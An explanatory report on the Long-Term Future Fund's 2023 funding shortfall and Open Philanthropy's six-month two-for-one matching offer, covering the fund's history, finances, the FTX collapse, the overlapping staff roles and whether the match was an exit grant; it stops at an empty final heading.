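# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 funding appeal and Open Philanthropy's matching offer

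## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and who paid for it?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants, mainly for work on the dangers of advanced AI. In August 2023 it said publicly that it could not pay for many projects it judged worth funding. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker and the fund's biggest institutional backer, had replaced its fixed grants with an offer to give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to a cap. The appeal and the offer also covered a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF).

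### EA Funds and its legal home

Both funds were part of EA Funds, an organisation that pooled donations and gave them out as grants. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organisations, built EA Funds in early 2017 while taking part in Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups. In *EA Funds* (2018), an update on the young project, CEA argued that people often set up a recurring donation and seldom review it, and that having a few well-informed people choose for everyone would spare many donors from repeating the same research. By 2022 there were four funds: the LTFF, the EAIF, one for animal welfare and one for global health and development. Together they paid out about $35M that year.

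The legal position is confusing, mostly because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) shared its name with the legal entity that contained it. CEA ran EA Funds as one of its own projects until December 2020, when the head of EA Funds began reporting to the board instead of to CEA's executive director, as CEA announced. Both projects stayed inside one legal entity, which was also called CEA until 2022, according to the projects' leadership in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. The entity then became Effective Ventures, so a 2023 gift to the LTFF was legally a gift to one of two Effective Ventures charities, one British and one American. EA Funds had its own leader and made its own plans, but it depended on Effective Ventures to pay out the grants and do the legal work.

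### What the fund was for

The Long-Term Future Fund takes its name from longtermism, the view that people who will live in the far future matter morally, that there may be enormous numbers of them, and that improving their prospects is therefore among the most important things anyone can do now. Most longtermists think the clearest way to do this is to prevent a catastrophe that would end civilisation or permanently cripple it. In 2020 the fund said it aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from advanced AI and pandemics, and, as a second purpose, to promote longtermist ideas. When a donor asked in 2023 what counted as a global catastrophic risk, the fund replied that it had no specific definition in mind and in practice concentrated on existential risks.

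The fund spent most of its money on AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that about two thirds of its grants in 2023 were related to AI safety. The fund had no technical expert in biosecurity at the time. The EAIF instead paid for projects that spread effective altruism or helped people practise it, such as local groups, podcasts and a short introductory book in Czech, which received $8,300.

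### Small grants, at any time, to almost anyone

Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the LTFF alone at first. The plan was for him to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but could not make through his employer. He found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own budget in the area grew quickly, and he stepped down in 2018. In a statement published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, he argued that his successors should be people who could not make most of their grants by other means. A committee took over, and by late 2020 it consisted of five volunteers.

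The fund grew much bigger under Asya Bergal, who joined in 2020, became its chair in February 2021, and also worked at Open Philanthropy from that April. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Bergal describes the old system as three rounds a year with around 50 applications each. She pushed for a form that stayed open all year and let anyone apply for anything. Other funders either had fixed rounds or would consider only certain kinds of project, and Bergal guesses that the open form brought in good applications that those funders never saw.

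In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3M. From March 2022 to March 2023, according to the fund, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1M, an average of $34,600. It believed that no other funder with longtermist or effective altruist motives had made as many small grants in that time. Much of the money went to individuals who wanted a few months' pay to do independent research or to move into AI safety from another field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the median AI safety grant as $25,000 for the LTFF and about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, so the two mostly funded different things.

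EA Funds had one full-time employee, its head Caleb Parikh, and the LTFF's managers generally worked on the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager who wrote the August appeal with Parikh, argues that this is a strength because people who spend most of their week on AI safety research or running an organisation should be better at spotting good work than full-time grantmakers, who rarely find out how their choices turned out (Linch 2023). Bergal had come to doubt that part-time managers could handle the workload. Managers missed applicants' deadlines, the median reply took 29 days, and most applications were reviewed closely by one manager, with the chair as a second check. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, went further and objected to a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision.

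Linch also gave donors a case against this niche in the appeal. Small grants to individuals help to sustain a community of people who rely on one grant application after another, and some of them might do more good in an ordinary job in technology, policy or academia. The fund also had less control over its grantees than an employer has over staff. The strength of this case depends on what the grantees would otherwise have done, and the fund had little systematic evidence on that. In 2023 it was still working with outside investigators to evaluate its past grants.

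### Three grants from 2022

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, explain some of the individual decisions.

The largest of the three grants, $316,000 in June 2022, went to SERI MATS. This eight-week programme paired promising newcomers to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend) with established researchers as mentors. The grant was about nine times the fund's average and slightly above $300,000, which EA Funds gave as the top of its usual range. A year later, Linch reported that the programme had become well established and that several participants now worked on alignment full-time.

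Daniel Filan received $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of AXRP, a podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers. The money covered Filan's time as well as hosting, editing and transcription. Bergal, who assessed the application, had listened to several episodes and thought informal conversation can show better than papers why researchers chose a problem and how confident they are in their results.

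The third grant gave three people $200,000 for four months to build Manifold Markets, a site where users bet play money on future events. Zhang recommended it as an investment in a strong software team, without relying on any argument that play-money markets would improve the world. By June 2023 Zhang was less sure about the grant. The site was doing at least as well as expected, but effective altruism had lost a large part of its funding since the grant was made, so spending $200,000 meant giving up more elsewhere.

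All three were among the highlights EA Funds showed to donors, so they are not typical. Linch also warned that any single project on the list had a fairly high chance of being funded elsewhere in some form.

Published totals for the fund's grantmaking in this period differ because they cover different months and probably include different things. The $9.1M above covers March to March. Linch gives $12M for the calendar year 2022. Bergal and colleagues count 327 grants and $12.16M over sixteen months, which also comes to about $9.1M a year. Linch's figure may be higher because it includes payments on grants the fund had approved earlier.

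### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. It was far larger than any of the EA Funds. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its 2023 spending on AI safety at about $46M, roughly ten times the LTFF's.

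Linch writes that Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84% of the EAIF's. According to a footnote, the two funds received $7.4M and $10M in donations, less than each paid out that year. The percentages are probably shares of donations received, and the dollar figures in the middle of this table assume so. The last row shows the amounts if they were instead shares of grants paid out.

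| 2022 | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Donations received | $7.4M | $10M |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 40% | 84% |
| Open Philanthropy's money, as a share of donations | $3.0M | $8.4M |
| Everyone else's money | $4.4M | $1.6M |
| Grants paid out | $12M | $13M |
| Open Philanthropy's money, if the share were of payouts | $4.8M | $10.9M |

Open Philanthropy gave the two funds about $11.4M in total on the first reading and about $15.7M on the second. Its own grants are only a rough check on these totals, and the footnote is the better guide. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022) lists $7.78M for both funds, awarded in February 2022 and spread over two years. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $4.93M for the EAIF alone, which brings the sum to $12.7M, closer to the first total. But Good Ventures also lists a further $3.15M for EA Funds, nearly all of it for regranting through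 the same two funds. If that money also belonged to 2022, the sum would be close to the second total.

Open Philanthropy's 40% share is approximate. Bergal and colleagues put it at about 45% for 2022, which would be $3.3M of the LTFF's $7.4M in donations. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which relies on EA Funds' own page about its sources, attributes 40% to Open Philanthropy, about 50% to direct donations and the rest to other institutions. On the same total, direct donations would be around $3.7M and the other institutions' share $0.7M.

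None of this includes the cost of running the funds. EA Funds spent about $700,000 a year on operations for all four funds, or 2% of what it paid out. Most of that went on the LTFF and the EAIF because their grants were more complicated to administer. Usually 60% to 80% of the operations money went to Effective Ventures for payments, legal work and technology. The rest paid Parikh's salary of about $100,000, some contractors, and fund managers who accepted the $60 an hour on offer, though many worked unpaid. Open Philanthropy covered this whole budget, so the LTFF could tell the public that every dollar they gave went to grantees.

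When EA Funds announced the changes of August 2023, it stressed that most of the LTFF's money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy. The figures support this, though not by a wide margin. If half of the operations budget ($350,000) counts as support for the LTFF, Open Philanthropy's share in 2022 rises to about 43%, or to 47% using Bergal and colleagues' higher figure. Unlike the LTFF, the EAIF did not get most of its money from sources other than Open Philanthropy.

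Still, 40% is a lot to lose from one donor. Without Open Philanthropy's money, and if no one else had given more, the LTFF would have taken in about $370,000 a month in 2022 and the EAIF about $130,000. Both funds would also have needed someone else to pay for their operations.

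## Why did the fund run short of money in 2023?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was already spending more than it took in during 2022, when about $4.6M of its grants presumably came from earlier donations. Bergal and colleagues report that by 3 July 2023 it had $992,870 in reserve, after spending about $1M a month that spring. Income had also fallen, and on 2 August EA Funds estimated that the LTFF would receive about $120,000 a month in public donations, compared with an average of about $370,000 in 2022.

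| LTFF, per month | 2022 average | Expected from August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public donations | $370,000 | $120,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | $240,000 (through the match) |
| Grants paid out or planned | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Spending beyond new income | $380,000 | $640,000 |

More than half of the 2023 shortfall would have existed even if donors had given as much as they did in 2022. The fall in public donations accounts for nearly all of the rest. The end of Open Philanthropy's fixed grants added little, because a match of $2 for each dollar of the expected $120,000 in donations comes to about what Open Philanthropy gave in 2022. This holds only for the six months of the match. If Open Philanthropy's 40% was a share of grants paid out, which is the less likely reading, the match would have replaced only 60% of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2022.

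*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an overview from October 2023, attributes the funding gaps at the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund partly to their changed relationship with Open Philanthropy. This explanation fits the Infrastructure Fund much better. Open Philanthropy gave that fund about $700,000 a month in 2022, but matching its expected public donations of $67,000 a month would have brought in only $134,000 a month from Open Philanthropy.

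### FTX and Open Philanthropy's pause

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable foundation had quickly become a major funder of longtermist work, mainly through a programme called the Future Fund. The exchange collapsed in November 2022. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the programme's staff had resigned and could no longer process grants. Projects that had counted on FTX money now needed other funders.

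Open Philanthropy had nothing invested in FTX, but on 10 November 2022, before the Future Fund's staff had announced their resignation, it announced a pause on most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community (Karnofsky 2022, *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*). Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, expected FTX's grantees to turn to Open Philanthropy, which would then have to refuse a larger share of applicants. Its capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, while its spending had been rising as the field grew. It still made some urgent grants, especially small ones, and honoured its existing commitments.

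Open Philanthropy ended the pause around the turn of the year, as Karnofsky (2023) explained on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. To set a new bar for funding, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. As a rule of thumb, they asked which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. They also estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. If investments grew by 5% a year after inflation, it could spend about 8% of the starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50.

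Staff then divided the ranking into tiers. Open Philanthropy would fund everything in the top four tiers, and projects in the fifth if they took little time to investigate and created no expectation of lasting support. About 40% of its own past grants by value fell in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still qualify, but called the exercise messy and heavily dependent on intuition. Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, so the higher bar meant it would fund a smaller share of a larger pool of projects.

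How much of this reached the LTFF? It raised its own bar at the end of 2022, also because there was less money in the field as a whole. But Open Philanthropy's refusals probably explain few of its extra applications. Bergal, who worked at both organisations, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. Bergal gave the figure in a public question session hosted by Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. ("Linch" and "calebp" are the forum names of Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh.)

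### Why donors gave less

EA Funds changed its explanation during August. On 2 August it said that part of the decline was due to falls in cryptocurrency and technology shares. On 29 August, Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, attributed much of it to the collapse of FTX, which had left other longtermist organisations with funding gaps of their own to fill. They still cited the markets as a partial cause. Both explanations were guesses, and neither post gave figures on which donors had stopped giving. Public donations to the EAIF had also roughly halved, from about $130,000 a month to $67,000, so the two funds' declines probably shared at least one cause. The fall in the markets explains the start of the decline better than its persistence, since EA Funds was already hoping in August that a recent market recovery would bring some donors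 back.

Part of the drop is seasonal. The 2022 average includes December, when many people make their yearly donations, while the 2023 estimate comes from the months before August. In a comment on 1 September, Zhang put recent income at about $100,000 a month but expected an ordinary appeal in November to raise another $1M to $2M from year-end budgets. On those figures, public donations for the full year would be roughly $2M to $3.3M, against $4.4M in 2022. That is a drop of between a quarter and a half, smaller than the two-thirds drop in the monthly averages.

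The fund had also done very little to keep its donors. Parikh admitted in the 2 August announcement to spending relatively little time on them, and guessed in a comment that EA Funds put about 100 times as much effort into evaluating grants as into raising money. In the September session, Linch said the experience of giving to the fund was to some degree "non-existent", because until recently the fund had not even offered to talk to its largest donors. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, had not been raising money for the LTFF in public because of reservations about it.

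This neglect was probably nothing new, so it cannot by itself explain a sudden fall. But donors now had less information than before. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* acknowledges that Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports when applications began to overwhelm the managers, and that the fund published none on its grants after 2021 until the summer of 2023. That July, one reader asked the fund for a list of its accomplishments, saying it would make some potential donors easier to convince.

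At least one person gave a different reason for not donating. A LessWrong user called sapphire wrote that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not suspected that AI safety funding helps advance AI capabilities. Nobody can verify this claim, but the sum was about three months of the fund's public donations.

### More applications, and better ones

Bergal and colleagues give the average number of applications per month:

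| Period | Applications per month |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | 35 |
| 2022 | 69 |
| 2023, up to the summer | 90 |

Habryka spoke in the September session of a rise of "like 5x over the past 1-2 years", especially in the last eight months. If this referred to applications, the fivefold figure is right, but the rise took longer than that. The fund received about 18 applications a month in 2020, so 90 a month is five times the 2020 level and about 2.6 times the level of late 2021.

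The timing also limits how much of the growth FTX's collapse can explain. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal writes that the collapse brought in more applications and made each decision harder because less money was available. Yet about 60% of the increase since late 2021 had already appeared in the 2022 average, and FTX was still giving money away for most of that year. A commenter on LessWrong offered an explanation that covers both periods. FTX's generous funding had encouraged many people to enter the field, and when FTX failed, those people had to apply elsewhere.

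Some of the demand came from SERI MATS, a programme the LTFF had supported. In the summer of 2023, many participants applied for money to continue the research they had begun there. Habryka said in the August appeal that these applications were highly time-sensitive and of higher quality than usual.

There is some evidence that applications in general had improved. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023), Parikh ranked six months of applications by the managers' scores and added up their cost. Funding all those that met the standard the fund had used until November 2022 would have cost about $7.5M, more than the fund had spent in any six months before that date. The estimate depends on managers scoring consistently from year to year. It is also less certain because the old bar was lower, and managers took less care over scores far from the current bar.

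### Was money really the problem?

On 19 July 2023, before any of the August announcements, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had long had more money than good projects, but that this had reversed in the past month or two. Wentworth, who had a grant from the LTFF, cautioned that this was mostly word of mouth.

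Several commenters agreed, and some thought the shortage had begun with FTX's collapse. One disagreed, having heard from Open Philanthropy staff that their real problem was a lack of qualified people to assess AI safety grants. Another commenter gave figures that seemed to support this. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3M, and the LTFF made 135, averaging $38,000. If the two could handle only a similar number of grants, extra money would not necessarily reach more people. Someone else replied that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants, as funders do when they are short of money.

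Staff time does seem to have been a serious limit for Open Philanthropy. Bergal said in September that it had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and no open application for them. When an anonymous questioner asked why Open Philanthropy did not just fund the LTFF's best unfunded projects, Habryka answered that it lacked the staff. The LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time people, and Habryka thought Open Philanthropy would need to hire to take on those grants too.

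The LTFF was short of staff, but in the summer of 2023 it was also clearly short of money. Bergal and colleagues disclosed that it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that passed its bar. Managers had already assessed those applications and wanted to fund them, so having more managers would not have got the grants paid.

A reader called Mckiev doubted the claim in Wentworth's post, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, Mckiev pointed out that the fund's statistics page showed $2M in the bank. Mckiev thought it would be more persuasive if the managers published a list of, say, 20 grants worth $10M that they wanted to make. Zhang replied on 10 August that the balance was $1.8M, some of which the fund had promised to grantees but not yet paid. The fund was also giving out more each month than it received, even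 though it had raised its bar for grants twice since November 2022. Mckiev accepted the answer and apologised for missing the fund's recent posts.

The other published figures support Zhang. The LTFF had just under $1M in reserve in early July, and in August Zhang and Parikh again put it at roughly $1M, this time including explicit promises from donors. Either amount would cover about one month of grants at the spring rate, and even $1.8M with none of it already committed would have lasted less than two months.

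The fund kept a small reserve on purpose. Its managers spread money over a few months but did not normally save from one year to the next. Zhang and Parikh explain that the managers did not consider themselves experts on when longtermists should spend, that donors could invest idle money more boldly than the fund could, and that people had complained about slow payments. The policy let donors decide how much the fund spent, but it also meant that a bad half-year for donations affected applicants almost at once.

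### The warnings in August

EA Funds gave its first full public warning on 2 August, in the post that also announced the match. Zhang and Parikh's account of marginal grants was on the Effective Altruism Forum by 10 August and appeared on LessWrong on 11 August. The main appeal came on 29 August, and the question session opened the next day.

By then nearly ten months had passed since FTX collapsed, and the fund's donations had been falling for about a year. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, posted on 7 August, gives an example of the harm done by the delay. Its writer had spent about six months deciding whether to do alignment research or to earn money and donate it, and none of the people they consulted had told them that the field was short of funds. Mckiev asked how many of the LTFF's existing donors knew about its situation, and Zhang was not sure. The managers had been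 spending their limited time on applications, and the relevant posts were at most two weeks old.

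## What did Open Philanthropy offer, and why a match instead of a grant?

Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a match that ran for six months from 2 August 2023. It offered to add $2 for every $1 the public gave to the LTFF or the EAIF, up to $3.5M per fund, so $1.75M in public donations would use up the match for one fund.

The match could provide more or less than the support it replaced, depending on how donors responded. The table compares six months of the match with half of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2022. As before, it assumes that the 2022 shares of 40% and 84% were shares of donations received.

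| Open Philanthropy's money over six months | LTFF | EAIF |
|---|---|---|
| At the 2022 rate | $1.5M | $4.2M |
| Match, if donations came in as expected | $1.4M | $0.8M |
| Match, if donors reached the cap | $3.5M | $3.5M |

With a full match, the LTFF would get more than twice as much from Open Philanthropy as it did in an average half of 2022, but the EAIF would get less than before.

### The conditions

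Claire Zabel, the senior programme officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building grants, wrote Open Philanthropy's part of the announcement that EA Funds published. She based the offer on past experience. The funds seemed to have reasonable processes, and they had often supported projects that Open Philanthropy thought valuable but had not come across itself. Open Philanthropy would pay only while the funds operated broadly as they had before, presumably because past experience would be a poor guide to a fund that had since changed a great deal. The funds could still do other things without matching money.

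EA Funds expected to meet this condition and promised to warn donors if that changed. But the condition was in some tension with the aim of making the funds more independent. By September, Parikh was rethinking the EAIF's strategy and said substantive changes were plausible.

Open Philanthropy would not match a funder that gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5M a year, or one that seemed to give more than $20M a year to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk reduction. Zabel thought that matching such donors might make the funds "more dependent on current major donors", and the match was meant to find new ones. The $5M limit can hardly have mattered, because $3.5M of public donations was enough to exhaust both matches. The $20M limit was stricter, since it ruled out a large foundation even if its gift to the LTFF was small. One rich donor could still have filled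 both matches within these limits, which would have done little to broaden the funds' support.

Open Philanthropy did not promise to continue matching after six months. It said it might, plausibly at a lower rate, since by then the funds would have had more time to get to know other funders.

The announcement also left a gap in the budget for running EA Funds, which Open Philanthropy had been covering in full. When a reader asked who would pay now, Parikh was not sure, but mentioned a separate appeal, a charge on each fund or a few private donors as possibilities. At some point after May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to EA Funds, totaling $5,026,513, partly for operating costs and partly for regranting through the LTFF and the EAIF. The regranting money may include the match.

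### The people who worked for both

Until August 2023, the chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy, where Zabel supervised them. Zabel also sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. Zabel had met Parikh regularly throughout Parikh's time in charge, for updates and to advise on anything from daily business to strategy.

| | Role at the funds or Effective Ventures | Role at Open Philanthropy | Change announced on 2 August |
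|---|---|---|---|
| Asya Bergal | LTFF chair since February 2021 | Community-building team since April 2021 | To step down as chair in October |
| Max Daniel | EAIF chair since mid-2021 | Community-building team since November 2022 | Stepped down as chair that day |
| Claire Zabel | Board member who advised Parikh | Supervisor of Bergal and Daniel | Parikh would meet a board member from outside Open Philanthropy instead |

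According to EA Funds, the ties were looser than they appear. Open Philanthropy attached few restrictions to its grants, and as an organisation it saw little of the funds' work, though Bergal and Daniel saw a lot of it. People who worked for both did their fund work as volunteers.

Open Philanthropy benefited from the arrangement. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal writes that reading the LTFF's applications gave a sense of what people wanted to work on, which was useful at Open Philanthropy. The experience also led Bergal to push colleagues there to make grants faster and look into some areas sooner.

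When the LTFF's best unfunded projects came up in the September question session hosted by Linch, Parikh said that sharing a chair with Open Philanthropy "has helped less than one might naively think". Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating every application that the LTFF liked but could not afford. The two were working out a way for the LTFF to share applications that Open Philanthropy would be free to ignore.

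The double role also caused problems for the LTFF. Zhang attributed some of its past dysfunction to Bergal's uncertainty about whether an hour spent on the fund did more good than an hour at Open Philanthropy. Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, commented on Bergal's post that managers had so little time that they struggled to assess new organisations with large budgets, and were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them. Parikh also found that some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either Parikh or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary. At least some of the deference therefore came from the managers themselves, and a change of chair would not necessarily end it.

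The separation was only partial. EA Funds said it was "unlikely to allow" anyone to chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and added in a footnote that this was not a strong commitment. Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager at the LTFF, corrected a commenter who thought nobody would work for both. He said the plan covered only chairs, and Open Philanthropy employees could still be ordinary fund managers, though presumably they would be a minority. EA Funds announced no change to the Effective Ventures board, and it expected Open Philanthropy to initially fund a new programme of information security grants.

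It also had nobody ready to take over. Parikh became acting chair of the EAIF while also running EA Funds, and in early September the LTFF was still looking for Bergal's successor. Habryka thought it "kind of bad" that Daniel had left before the EAIF found a replacement, but did not know the details. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, the LTFF's advertisement for the job, offered a three-month trial and gave "(some) worldview diversification away from Open Phil" as part of the case for the fund.

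### Why both sides wanted more distance

Parikh writes that the collapse of FTX's Future Fund made both organisations more interested in having a visibly independent grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's staff approached Parikh with proposals earlier in 2023, and the two sides then worked out the plan together.

For EA Funds, much of the problem was that so many projects now depended on one funder. People running a small project had a reason not to criticise Open Philanthropy in public if it was their only realistic source of money. Linch and calebp hoped that a strong independent fund would let these people disagree with Open Philanthropy without worrying about their next grant. EA Funds also wanted to be free to fund work that it found promising but Open Philanthropy did not.

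The fund was more modest about how different its judgement would be from Open Philanthropy's. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh expected no substantive change in worldview, only a somewhat lower chance of repeating Open Philanthropy's mistakes. Parikh told a commenter that the funds would not set out to oppose Open Philanthropy's perspective, though they would probably decide some grants differently. Zhang meant to rely less on Open Philanthropy's judgements but had found them useful, spending less time checking a project for reputational risk if Open Philanthropy had already funded it and sometimes asking its staff about technical fields such as biosecurity. Any large increase in the variety of views would therefore have to come from the new chairs and managers, but Parikh was mainly looking for good judgement and grantmaking skill in them.

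Both organisations also worried about their reputations. EA Funds said one benefit of separation was a lower risk that either one's actions would harm the other, and Linch and calebp reported that this was part of Open Philanthropy's motive. Neither side named an incident. The ties may also have put off some donors. One commenter, who had given to effective altruist causes for years, wrote that the two funds had looked like a "slush fund" for Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures to hand out to their friends, but later allowed that this impression might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF.

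Parikh expected the independence to have drawbacks. EA Funds would have to spend far more of its time raising money, and would probably turn down applications that were good enough for other funders in the field.

Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy was balancing two aims. It wanted other people to make grants in its areas, in case it had blind spots, but it also wanted to save its money for the projects it thought best. The match was meant to "amplify the impact" of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and judged them a good place to give. Zabel added that donors should not necessarily read it as a strong endorsement, "especially going forwards".

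### Why not just a smaller grant?

Open Philanthropy could have kept giving fixed grants and made them smaller each year, but it would still have been deciding how much money the funds deserved. According to EA Funds, fixed grants can also make public donations fungible. A donation is fungible if another funder responds to it by giving less, so that the money in effect goes somewhere the donor did not choose.

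Suppose Open Philanthropy thinks the LTFF should have $6M to spend and expects the public to give $2M, so it grants the other $4M. If the public gives $3M the next time, Open Philanthropy may grant only $3M. The LTFF still has $6M, and Open Philanthropy has an extra $1M for its other projects. People who gave to the LTFF because they preferred its judgement to Open Philanthropy's have unknowingly helped fund those projects.

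Let *D* be public donations and *B* the budget Open Philanthropy has in mind for the fund. If Open Philanthropy fills the gap with a grant, it gives *B − D*, and the fund ends up with *B* whatever the public gives. Under the match, Open Philanthropy gives 2*D*, so the fund ends up with 3*D* until *D* reaches $1.75M. Beyond that, Open Philanthropy's contribution stays at $3.5M, and the fund ends up with *D* + $3.5M.

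The gap-filling grant is an extreme case. If Open Philanthropy cut its next grant by 30 cents for each extra public dollar, a donor would still add 70 cents. A grant it had already awarded would not shrink, and its grant of February 2022 covered two years, so any effect would have been slow. Linch and calebp say only that an extra dollar "could" have reduced Open Philanthropy's grants by a dollar, and they give no example of this happening. How much the fixed grants weakened public donations is unknown. With the match, donors at least knew in advance how Open Philanthropy would respond to their money.

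Zabel disclosed that the matching funds would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants, so a donor to the LTFF was now moving Open Philanthropy's money towards the fund instead of away from it.

Fixed grants had also affected which applications the LTFF looked at. Zhang explained in September that Open Philanthropy did not seem to want to fund an organisation directly and then again through the LTFF, so the LTFF had spent less effort on organisations, though not individuals, that Open Philanthropy already supported. Zhang hoped the match would end this. It is not obvious why it would, since $2 of every matched $3 still came from Open Philanthropy, and an organisation supported by both would still receive Open Philanthropy's money twice.

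The same arithmetic makes the match an odd route to financial independence for the LTFF. Open Philanthropy had provided 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and would provide 67% of new income for as long as the match lasted. To bring that share back to 40% by the end of the six months, the LTFF would have needed $5.25M in public donations, about seven times what it expected. Open Philanthropy's share of the EAIF's income would fall, from 84% to 67%. In the short run, then, the LTFF stood to gain independence from Open Philanthropy's opinion of it, because donors would now decide how much it received. Linch and calebp called the match a "realistic intermediary step" while they looked for funders of their own.

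### Was it an exit grant?

On 30 August, in the comments on the main appeal, Parikh suggested that the match was some evidence that Open Philanthropy valued donations to the funds above its other options, since it would otherwise have little reason to encourage people to give. Michael St. Jules, a reader of the forum, replied the next day with a less flattering interpretation, that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund the LTFF and the EAIF less in future and the match might be a last large payment before it cut back. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants, and St. Jules thought it "pretty plausible" that the funds no longer met it. Even if they did, St. Jules added, Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose grants itself, and Bergal and Daniel would now have more time to help.

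St. Jules compared the match to the end of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (Robinson and Berger, 2021) announced that the programme's staff were leaving to run a new organisation, Just Impact, after more than $130M in grants over six years. St. Jules believed that Open Philanthropy had concluded the work no longer met its bar. Open Philanthropy said that Just Impact would be freer to follow its own strategy and could raise money from other donors, advantages much like those it gave in 2023. A funder that is backing away may also cite independence, so that reason alone cannot show whether Open Philanthropy was backing away from the Long-Term Future Fund.

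Just Impact received far more money, though. Open Philanthropy gave it $52M over three and a half years, a figure it updated in May 2024. That is about $15M a year, roughly two thirds of the programme's earlier average, and Just Impact did not have to find matching donors first. The offer to the LTFF and the EAIF lasted six months, and EA Funds forecast that they would receive about $2.2M between them. That would have been rather small for a parting payment, and the offer explicitly allowed for renewal, so "last" is hard to justify.

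St. Jules wrote that about half of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist grants no longer met its funding bar, close to the 45% that Karnofsky's estimate implies. In a March comment on *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky expected to end support for more grantees than usual, and said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give them time to plan. A six-month match fits that approach well. But the 45% is an average over many grants, so it doesn't show whether these two funds met the bar.

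Linch and calebp set the EAIF's target at $800,000 a month by estimating how much of its past spending was above Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. The fund paid out about $1.1M a month in 2022, so they seem to have thought that about a quarter of the money fell below that bar. Open Philanthropy gave them only brief input, and they did not check the result with it.

For the LTFF, the evidence points the other way, but it comes from Zhang, who was raising money for the fund. Zhang believed that the LTFF had tried to match Open Philanthropy's bar in 2021 and 2022. By the summer of 2023 the fund was so short of money that Zhang thought its marginal grants were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, and was moderately confident that a typical longtermist grantmaker there would agree. Zhang also acknowledged, as weak evidence against the LTFF, that no other institution had offered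 to cover its funding gap, and recalled talk since early 2022 of closing the fund and moving its work to a larger organisation.

St. Jules's case is weakest where it suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted to do this work itself. Open Philanthropy was already short of grantmakers, and chairing the LTFF was a part-time job, so Bergal's departure as chair would not free nearly enough time to replace the fund.

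St. Jules was right about the direction, since Open Philanthropy wanted the funds to rely on it less and its staff had proposed the change. The match is also poor evidence that it rated the funds highly, because Zabel had warned donors not to read it as a strong endorsement. But nothing either side published indicates that Open Philanthropy had judged the LTFF to be below its bar, and it would be odd to offer a fund it had judged that way up to $3.5M in six months, more than twice its 2022 rate. There is a better case that it had judged the EAIF to be below its bar, since the EAIF stood to lose money however much its donors gave.

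## How was the funding gap calculated?

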